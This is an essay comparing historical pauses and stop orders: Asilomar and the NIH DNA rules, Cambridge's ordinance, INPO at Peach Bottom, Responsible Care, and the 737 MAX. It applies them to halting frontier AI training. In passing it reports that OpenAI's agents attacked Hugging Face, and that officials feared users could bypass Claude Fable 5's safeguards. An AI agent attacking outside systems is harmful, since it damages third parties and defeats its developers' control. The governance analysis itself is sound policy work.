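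The Pentagon routinely uses such priority orders for military equipment. Anyone who wilfully disobeys one can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but its chief executive would take the threat of prison seriously. This part of the Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

Priority orders work best for products a company already sells. The Pentagon could probably have used one to get access to Claude ahead of commercial customers, but whether it could also have used one to remove the two restrictions is less clear. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could argue that the exception is meant for commercial matters such as price and delivery, and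 doesn't let a supplier restrict military operations. Hegseth didn't carry out the threat, so no court had to decide the question.

The government would find it harder to order a model that doesn't exist. The regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. A supplier may also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that product in the past two years. A developer might therefore be able to refuse an order for a model that only its staff use.

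The government's lawyers could reply that training models is Anthropic's business and that the company can plainly train another. They could also cite Trump's March 2020 order directing officials to use the Act to make General Motors build ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to build them, so the order didn't test whether the Act can force an unwilling company to develop a new product. Anthropic could argue that the next Claude is a research project with an uncertain result, unlike a ventilator with an existing design. That seems the better argument, though a court might defer to the president during a war.

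The Constitution also limits what a president can do without Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress hadn't given him that power. A president who wanted to take over a developer's data centres and continue training would face the same objection unless a statute clearly allowed it.

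Compelled training might also violate the First Amendment. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that code is expression, so the government was forcing it to speak. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the courts settled the question. An AI developer would have a somewhat stronger claim, because training shapes what a model tells people. The government would reply that it was buying a tool and didn't care about the developer's message.

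Even a valid order wouldn't guarantee a good model. The power to prioritize some contracts doesn't cover employment contracts, so the engineers could resign. Those who stayed might work slowly or badly, and the Pentagon would have to trust a model whose makers had been forced to build it.

A government that wants faster progress can more easily pay a willing rival, as the Pentagon did when it turned to other suppliers, than compel a company to end its pause. It would have a reason to try to compel the company only if that company was far ahead of the others, or if all of them had stopped.

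### A release that the government stopped

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was the opposite case. The Commerce Department's export order applied to foreign nationals, apparently because officials feared that users could bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no specific details of the national security concern.

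Anthropic cut off American users too because it couldn't reliably check nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the controls lasted 18 days and that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July as part of an agreement with the government.

Anthropic obeyed this order but sued over the Pentagon's measures. The two responses are consistent, because a state usually has a stronger claim to stop a dangerous activity than to make someone carry one out. A health inspector, for example, can close a restaurant but can't order the chef to cook. Stopping a release is also easier in practice, since it doesn't depend on the skill and goodwill of the company's engineers.

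This makes a stop order easier to abuse, particularly if it is short. Anthropic obtained its first court order against the Pentagon's measures 17 days after suing. If it had challenged the export controls on the day they arrived and won just as quickly, the controls would have ended one day sooner.

Export law was also poorly suited to the danger officials apparently had in mind. An American criminal could bypass Fable 5's safeguards as easily as a foreign one, but the order did not restrict American users.

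## Genetic engineering in the 1970s: a pause begun by scientists and taken over by public bodies

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists worldwide to stop certain genetic engineering experiments, and their colleagues stopped. Within three years, a federal agency had written rules for the research, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had made them law. The pause began without a government order, but most of the conditions that helped it succeed are missing in AI.

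The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting DNA from two organisms with enzymes and joining the pieces. They then insert it into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes whenever it divides.

### The letter and the halt

Researchers at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers of recombinant DNA. The academy set up a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. The committee's letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, and because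 strains of it live in the human gut, an escaped bacterium might spread the new genes.

The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay worthwhile research. It wanted scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to form an advisory committee and write guidelines. In their letter of July 2026, the AI employees also asked a government for help, but they didn't ask anyone to stop in the meantime.

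Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so "universally observed" probably means that no violation came to light.

### Asilomar

In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the halt should end. Most were scientists, including 52 from abroad, but 16 journalists and four lawyers also attended. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) that concern about the dangers had prompted the meeting, but that most people there were more excited about doing the research.

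Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead with safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. Protection would be strict at first, and scientists would adjust it as they learned more. They would still put off the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly infectious organisms.

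The participants were able to end most of the halt after seven months because scientists could now breed weakened bacteria that would hardly survive outside a laboratory. The organisers expected this safeguard to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

### How the NIH guidelines matched containment to risk

NIH used the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules while its new advisory committee wrote detailed ones. Many people wrote letters criticizing an early draft, mostly for being too lax. After a public hearing, NIH director Donald Fredrickson released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar rules, according to the announcement (National Institutes of Health, 1976).

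*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the guidelines' two containment scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice on an open bench, to P4, a sealed facility with air locks and showers. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a weakened strain that researchers had also tested in animals. Each experiment needed a level on both scales. The levels below are for experiments in which a scientist inserts a mixture of DNA fragments without knowing which genes they carry.

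| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

The requirements were highest for primates because their DNA was the most likely to carry viruses or genes that could affect people. A scientist who first purified a single fragment and showed that it contained no harmful genes could go down one level on one of the scales. For a purified fragment of bird DNA, for example, P2 and EK2 were enough.

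By January 1977, NIH had not certified any EK3 strain, and few P4 facilities existed. Most laboratories therefore still could not do the mixed-fragment experiments with primate DNA. The guidelines also prohibited some experiments outright, including any release of the new organisms into the environment.

AI developers' safety frameworks also attach stronger safeguards to greater dangers. But a laboratory that had bred a weakened strain couldn't certify it for its own use. The NIH director did that on the committee's advice. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself in September 2026 that Astra's safeguards were good enough. The NIH committee wasn't fully independent, though. Most of its members were researchers, and David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter, led the group that wrote its first draft.

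### Whom the guidelines bound

Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, states that the guidelines were binding only on research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies adopted them for research they funded. Private companies had no legal duty to comply, though most chose to.

In its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) noted that scientists could ignore the voluntary Asilomar rules without penalty, and expected compliance to decline over time. The NIH also considered refusing to fund any recombinant DNA research, but this would not necessarily have stopped it, because private funders and other countries could still pay for it.

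Only Congress could set rules for everyone in the country. In 1977 and 1978, members introduced several bills, which ranged from licensing laboratories to imposing a complete moratorium until the risks had been assessed. Four committees held hearings, and the two main bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

One dispute was about whether federal standards should preempt local ones. Harvard, by then in conflict with its own city, wanted them to, and the House bill was a compromise on this point, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. A much weaker bill in 1980 would only have required companies and others outside the guidelines to tell the government what they were doing. It also failed, and by then many scientists had come to think that the original fears were exaggerated.

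### Cambridge makes its own decision

In early 1976, Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research. It announced a public meeting about the building work in a newspaper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the dispute from a local newspaper in June and called hearings. The first took place on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines.

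Cambridge didn't fund the research, but Massachusetts towns had broad powers to prevent "causes of sickness", so the city could regulate anyone within its borders, whoever paid for their work.

On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It covered only experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to *Current Opinion*, an article by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had campaigned on the issue. Scheffler and The Harvard Crimson describe a halt to all recombinant DNA work. The narrower version is more likely, because the council's new review board also had to study research at level P3. The council later extended the moratorium, which lasted about seven months in all.

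The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members of the review board. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the first two groups would spend their time trying to win over the third. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists disagreed about the danger, so he thought it would be extremely hard to find experts without preconceived views. He instead appointed residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse, a nun and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

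The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides much as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day (2026). Its members agreed that the research should go ahead, with more safeguards than NIH required. People with no experience of biological research had reached a detailed technical decision, which is encouraging for anyone who wants outsiders to judge AI models. But they started from written guidelines, and nobody has an equally detailed set for frontier AI.

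The Cambridge City Council passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that Vellucci had fought for a complete ban but voted for the ordinance when the ban failed.

The ordinance made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA experiments in Cambridge. Laboratories also had to test their new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and make every effort to check whether bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more containment than P3 and EK2. If NIH lowered its requirements for an experiment, a city committee had to approve the change before local laboratories could follow it.

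A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close it. A full year of fines would have totaled $73,000, so closure was the more serious threat. California's SB 53 gives officials no comparable power over an AI developer.

Cambridge could regulate research only within the city. Tom Maniatis, a Harvard biologist, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy, according to Gizmodo. An AI developer could leave a strict city or state in the same way, but leaving the country would be harder if it depended on American chips and engineers.

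### When companies arrived

The council reactivated the review board in 1980 to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). In 1981 the council extended the city's rules to this work. Councillor Saundra Graham said that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves" (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*).

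An accident tested the arrangement in June 1982, when a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen was then negotiating with the city for a plant that would grow such bacteria at 100 times the permitted scale. The company said the bacteria weren't dangerous, but its president had to take samples from the sewers and answer officials' questions.

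Scheffler found that biotechnology companies came to prefer places with local rules, because clear requirements made it less likely that a frightened public would suddenly stop their work. Ninety communities around Boston had adopted such rules by 2024, and the area has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted many of these companies anyway, but the rules evidently didn't drive the industry away, which is what opponents of state AI laws fear those laws will do. An AI company might likewise accept a law that could stop its training if the law also protected it from surprises like the export order of June 2026.

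### The questions the scientists left out

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a model of responsible self-government, a memory that Hurlbut (2025) calls "near-mythic" in *Taking responsibility*. The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy argued in a *Science* editorial for the fiftieth anniversary that the conference strengthened the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules for controversial technologies (reported in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025).

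The organisers limited the conference to laboratory safety and excluded the genetic alteration of human beings and deliberate misuse. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a campaign group critical of genetic engineering, said they dealt with "the means, not the ends". Before the conference, a member of the public had written to Berg about ethical and political questions. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of these debates in Germany and the United States, describes how the fear of escaped microbes then drew attention away from such questions.

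Self-interest also played a part. Berg later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*, an article on a later call to ban the editing of human embryos). This supports the suspicion that people who pause their own work may be trying to avoid stricter rules from others.

Yet the scientists' pause held, and it gave NIH time to form a committee, hear critics and tighten the Asilomar recommendations before the research had spread widely. The scientists were also able to agree because their question was narrow. In four days, biologists could decide which experiments needed an air lock, but they could hardly have settled whether people should ever redesign human genes. For the same reason, a pause to address the risk from an AI model's hacking ability would be easier to agree on than a broader one,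 but it would leave out questions such as who loses their job.

The critics are right that the public had little say at first. Residents of Cambridge gained a say mainly because dissenting scientists, a local newspaper and a combative mayor forced a public debate. But the citizens' board declined to discuss the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering because the city, which had authority over public health, had asked it only about public health. Citizens were now deciding, but the question before them was not much broader than before.

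Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people saw the scientists' pause as an admission of guilt, because they thought scientists wouldn't accept limits on harmless work. An AI company may hesitate to announce a pause for fear of the same reaction.

### Why the halt was easier to keep than an AI pause

In 1974 only a few groups planned to do these experiments, and NIH funded a large share of American biomedical research, so it could impose conditions without a new law. The US government buys AI models but doesn't pay for most of their training, so it can't impose conditions on the companies in the same way.

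Scientists also had less to gain from secretly breaking the halt than an AI company would have from secretly breaking a pause. Biologists earn credit for discoveries by publishing them, which would have exposed the violation. An AI company can profit from a secretly trained model by using it internally, or by selling it later without revealing when training began.

Commercial interests were not yet a large obstacle to a pause. In 1975, Berg and colleagues wrote that the new techniques had no practical applications yet, although Stanford had already applied for a patent on them. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before NIH released its guidelines. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a precedent for managing a new technology, but observes that commercial rivals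 rarely restrain themselves as scientific rivals may. AI developers already compete for customers and investors, so their position is closer to Biogen's in 1982, when Cambridge relied on a law and inspections, than to Berg's in 1974.

The halt was also narrow, covering two types of experiment while other research in molecular biology continued. Anthropic's summer pause was similarly limited to its higher-risk training environments. A halt to all frontier training would require much more of the people who had to keep it.

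The evidence then made it easier to relax the rules. By 1978, NIH had decided its guidelines were unnecessarily restrictive. It lowered the requirements in stages, and in 1981 it exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. That year David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. But scientists no longer controlled how the restrictions ended. The NIH committee, which by then had several members who weren't biologists, voted 17–3 in February 1982 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions that NIH funded.

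AI developers can't count on the same kind of reassurance. Years of safe work with one strain of *E. coli* are good evidence that next year's experiments with it will be safe, but each new AI model can do things the last one couldn't. The Hugging Face attack also showed that the danger from AI agents is real, whereas in 1976 NIH knew of no hazardous organism made with recombinant DNA.

Scientists in other countries had reasons to cooperate too. Britain wrote similar guidelines in 1976, though it prohibited no experiments outright. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientists' association, advised on the rules in both Western Europe and the United States.

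Governments also made a much broader promise, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). In 1982 the NIH committee decided not to add its own ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons because it thought the treaty covered this. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but was secretly running a large biological weapons programme at the time, and the treaty gave other countries no right to inspect its laboratories.

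## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: an industry body backed by a regulator

The companies that run American nuclear reactors inspect each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses the same plants and can shut them down. INPO inspects the plants more closely than the NRC does. But at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's warnings led to little change for more than two years, until the NRC shut the plant down.

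### Why one accident threatened every operator

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, so part of the core melted. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures" and described the operators' training as "greatly deficient". Staff at an Ohio plant had dealt with a similar stuck valve 18 months earlier, but nobody had warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

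The accident hurt companies whose reactors worked well. The NRC stopped licensing new plants until February 1980, so a utility with a finished reactor had to leave it idle. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator also has to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Congress had phased out an earlier government guarantee because it might make companies careless, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI. But the Act charges operators almost the same whatever their safety record, so careful companies help pay for accidents at careless ones.

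In 1979 the utilities set out their plans for an industry body in a *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*. The institute (INPO) would set benchmarks for excellence, evaluate plants independently and share operating experience, so that the next warning about a valve would reach every utility. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because each company's future depended on the worst operator in the industry.

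### How INPO puts pressure on a weak plant

INPO sends a team, which includes staff from other utilities, to watch people work at a plant. The team presents its findings to the chief executive at an exit meeting, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Weak plants get extra visits and an earlier re-inspection. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

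The ratings are confidential, but Rees describes closed meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how each utility had scored. This put pressure on executives who could ignore an engineer's report but cared about their peers' opinion.

Insurers also see the results. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, made receiving each INPO evaluation a condition of insuring Peach Bottom. Camacho reports that INPO's practices still help insurers decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

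INPO can't close a plant, so its last resort is to turn to the NRC. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox quote the phrase in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and count only two cases in which INPO had chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant.

### Peach Bottom

INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. It told the top two executives of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner, that managers and supervisors were unwilling to correct poor work. A year later, it gave the plant a rating of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned Philadelphia Electric's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, Pate added that "this pattern will not change" until the chief executive personally acknowledged what was wrong.

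The NRC also criticised "sloppy work practices and a sense of complacency" in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive privately in November. INPO saw some improvement that autumn and raised the rating to 4.

Operators were sleeping on duty at about that time, and had been for at least the five months before the end of March 1987, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). INPO therefore knew that supervision was poor, but apparently not that operators were asleep. Visiting inspectors were unlikely to catch them, since operators would probably stay awake during an inspection.

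Six General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired in late 1986 to make the operators more professional, made the discovery. They complained to the company's management without success, then told the NRC on 24 March 1987. A week later, the agency ordered the company to shut down the one running reactor within 36 hours. The other was already off for refuelling. Neither could restart until the company had produced a detailed plan for meeting the NRC's requirements.

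Even then, the executives mostly blamed the operators. In August, Pate told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach hadn't changed. The NRC's commissioners rejected the company's explanation in September, and INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. When INPO's team described the remaining problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised he had just reorganised the company.

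In December, the company let INPO read its internal interviews only after Pate insisted. Witnesses described video games, rubber band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. On 11 January 1988, Pate wrote to the board that corporate management was responsible. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

John Austin (1988), one of the two executives INPO had been warning, forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January. He wrote that management accepted full responsibility and had hired 29 people from outside the company. Within months, Austin resigned and the chief executive retired.

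The NRC allowed Peach Bottom to restart in April 1989. The shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC also proposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history, and smaller fines for 33 present or former operators, its first against individuals. The record fine was about 0.5% of the cost of the shutdown. California's SB 53 provides only for fines, not for the kind of shutdown order that mattered at Peach Bottom.

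The NRC's order was decisive, but INPO was still of some use. It had identified the deeper problem, the company's senior management, in 1985. After the shutdown, it could take this diagnosis to the board of a company that was losing money every month and needed the NRC's approval to restart. The NRC had issued its own warnings without effect, and acted only when whistleblowers gave it evidence that nobody could explain away.

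A regulator can also decide not to use its power. The Union of Concerned Scientists complains in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* that the NRC treated a case of sleeping on duty much more mildly in 2007, for no apparent reason.

### The chemical industry's version

American chemical companies had a similar problem after 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes, and required every member to adopt it.

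The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Members also had to make their policies public. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 of their facilities with nine questions about those policies, and only about one in ten answered all nine (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

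| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Visiting teams that include staff from other utilities | The companies themselves, with peer reviews from 1996 |
| Who sees the result | Chief executives and the insurer | The trade association |
| Last resort | NRC can shut the plant | Expulsion, which the association had never used |
| What the public can see | Ratings are secret | Each large plant's toxic emissions, under federal law |

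### Whether members polluted less

The government publishes those emissions, so outsiders could test whether the programme worked. King and Lenox examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, counting a pound of the most dangerous ones as equal to 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions for a facility of a given size and type, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level.

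Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined to escape public pressure and then made less effort.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence against a benefit. When the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed an effect in either direction.

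A fair comparison also has to account for companies choosing whether to join. If companies that find pollution hard to reduce are more likely to join, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might persuade the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without otherwise affecting pollution there.

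Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, roughly as much as the industry's pollution normally falls in four years. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7–9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some analyses. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version of the paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

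The programme did better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents. The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense because an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. AI developers might likewise cooperate much more readily on preventing the theft of their models, which hurts them directly, than on slowing development.

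### Outside checks without consequences

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the chemical association answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and outside verification of a new security programme. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent auditor.

Third-party certification seems not to have helped much. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after its introduction and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. The published emissions results also don't support Li and colleagues' suggestion, in their 2014 draft, that certification could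 reduce pollution. They had relied on an early version of the emissions study.

One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, and a company can have excellent procedures for measuring pollution without reducing it. The White House Accord has a similar weakness, since it lets the developer's own board decide how to respond to a bad audit.

Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, concludes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks with outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. Public disclosure can supply some of this pressure, since neighbours and journalists can act on a bad figure even if the trade association doesn't. INPO has managed without public disclosure because the NRC could act instead.

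### The case against INPO

INPO's defenders say, probably rightly, that operators wouldn't admit mistakes if the public could read about them. But people who live beside a plant can't find out if it has the lowest rating. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and in confidence. Pate's letter about Peach Bottom is public only because the company passed it to the NRC, which released it after a freedom of information request.

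Secrecy also makes it hard to measure INPO's success. Camacho cites Massachusetts Institute of Technology research that credits it with fewer unexpected shutdowns. But every American operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The system has had serious failures too. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, neither INPO nor the NRC noticed acid eating through the steel of the reactor's lid before workers found the damage in 2002, when only a thin lining was left.

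The regulator could also rely on the industry body so much that it stops being a credible threat. The NRC already leaves some oversight of training to INPO. In 2026, Nieh defended a plan for fewer NRC inspections partly by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is strong. If the NRC withdraws too far, INPO could lose the backing that made executives listen to it.

New companies may also stay out of INPO. Camacho reports that only one of nine firms in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. One start-up said it was too early to commit. Another, Oklo, backed by Sam Altman, hoped to join within the year. Start-ups that have never run a reactor have little experience of INPO's benefits and may see it as more red tape.

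### Whether AI developers could copy it

Several researchers want to adapt the nuclear model. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups could use their members' expertise to reduce risks. One such group is the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded in 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such work, finds scholars fairly optimistic about borrowing domestic nuclear safety rules. One proposal would require developers to show that risks stay below a set threshold, as reactor operators must.

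*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes that government and industry write standards together and that private auditors compete to check compliance. The experience of Responsible Care suggests caution about relying on competing private auditors, especially if developers can choose their own.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would follow a different precedent, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers under a federal agency. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to that authority, and it can expel them from the business. INPO lacks the advantages of compulsory membership and the power to expel companies from the industry.

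Competition would be a bigger obstacle to an AI version of INPO than the number of companies, since there are fewer frontier developers than there were nuclear utilities in 1979. Most utilities then had local monopolies, so an inspector from another utility could see everything without helping a competitor. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO would therefore need its own staff, who would work much like embedded evaluators. INPO has survived the opening of some American electricity markets to competition, but electricity is the same whoever sells it, and a plant gains little by hiding how it trains its operators.

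AI developers also depend less on each other's safety than nuclear companies do. After Three Mile Island, the NRC withheld licences from companies that had done nothing wrong. No American regulator stopped OpenAI's rivals after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's share sale went ahead four months later. A developer may gain customers from a competitor's accident, unless the accident is bad enough to turn the public or the government against the whole industry.

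*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company's caution depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. A company may take more care than is efficient if the main threat is an accident, but takes too little if it is poor profits. A utility with guaranteed customers had most to fear from an accident or a shutdown, while an AI developer in an expensive race may have more to fear from falling behind. According to the paper, insurers can be expected to help set a minimum level of safety for such companies, but not to make them as careful as they should be.

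The most important thing AI lacks is a regulator with the NRC's power to order a stop. Without one, an industry body founded today would have little more than informal pressure to work with, as Responsible Care did. It could usefully share warnings and embarrass a careless chief executive, but it probably couldn't make a developer pause if that meant losing its lead.

If Congress created such a power, as Amodei proposes, it would also have to decide when the industry body must report to the regulator. INPO gave Peach Bottom its lowest rating about 15 months before the shutdown. A law could require an AI body to report any such rating immediately and give the regulator a fixed time to decide whether the work may continue. This would make developers less frank with their inspectors, so the law should require reports of only the worst results and keep ordinary mistakes confidential.

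## Stopping aircraft and driverless cars: the Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise

In March 2019, aviation authorities around the world stopped airlines from flying Boeing's newest airliner, the 737 MAX, after two crashes killed 346 people. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later. No single authority controlled either product everywhere, and both companies had withheld important facts from their regulators.

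### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The agency has too few engineers to check everything itself, so the law lets it delegate some of the work. A large manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design meet the rules. The FAA then reviews their work and issues the certificate. The agency was supposed to delegate only familiar, low-risk work and check anything new or critical to safety itself.

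In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS read only one of the plane's two sensors. In both crashes that sensor failed, and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

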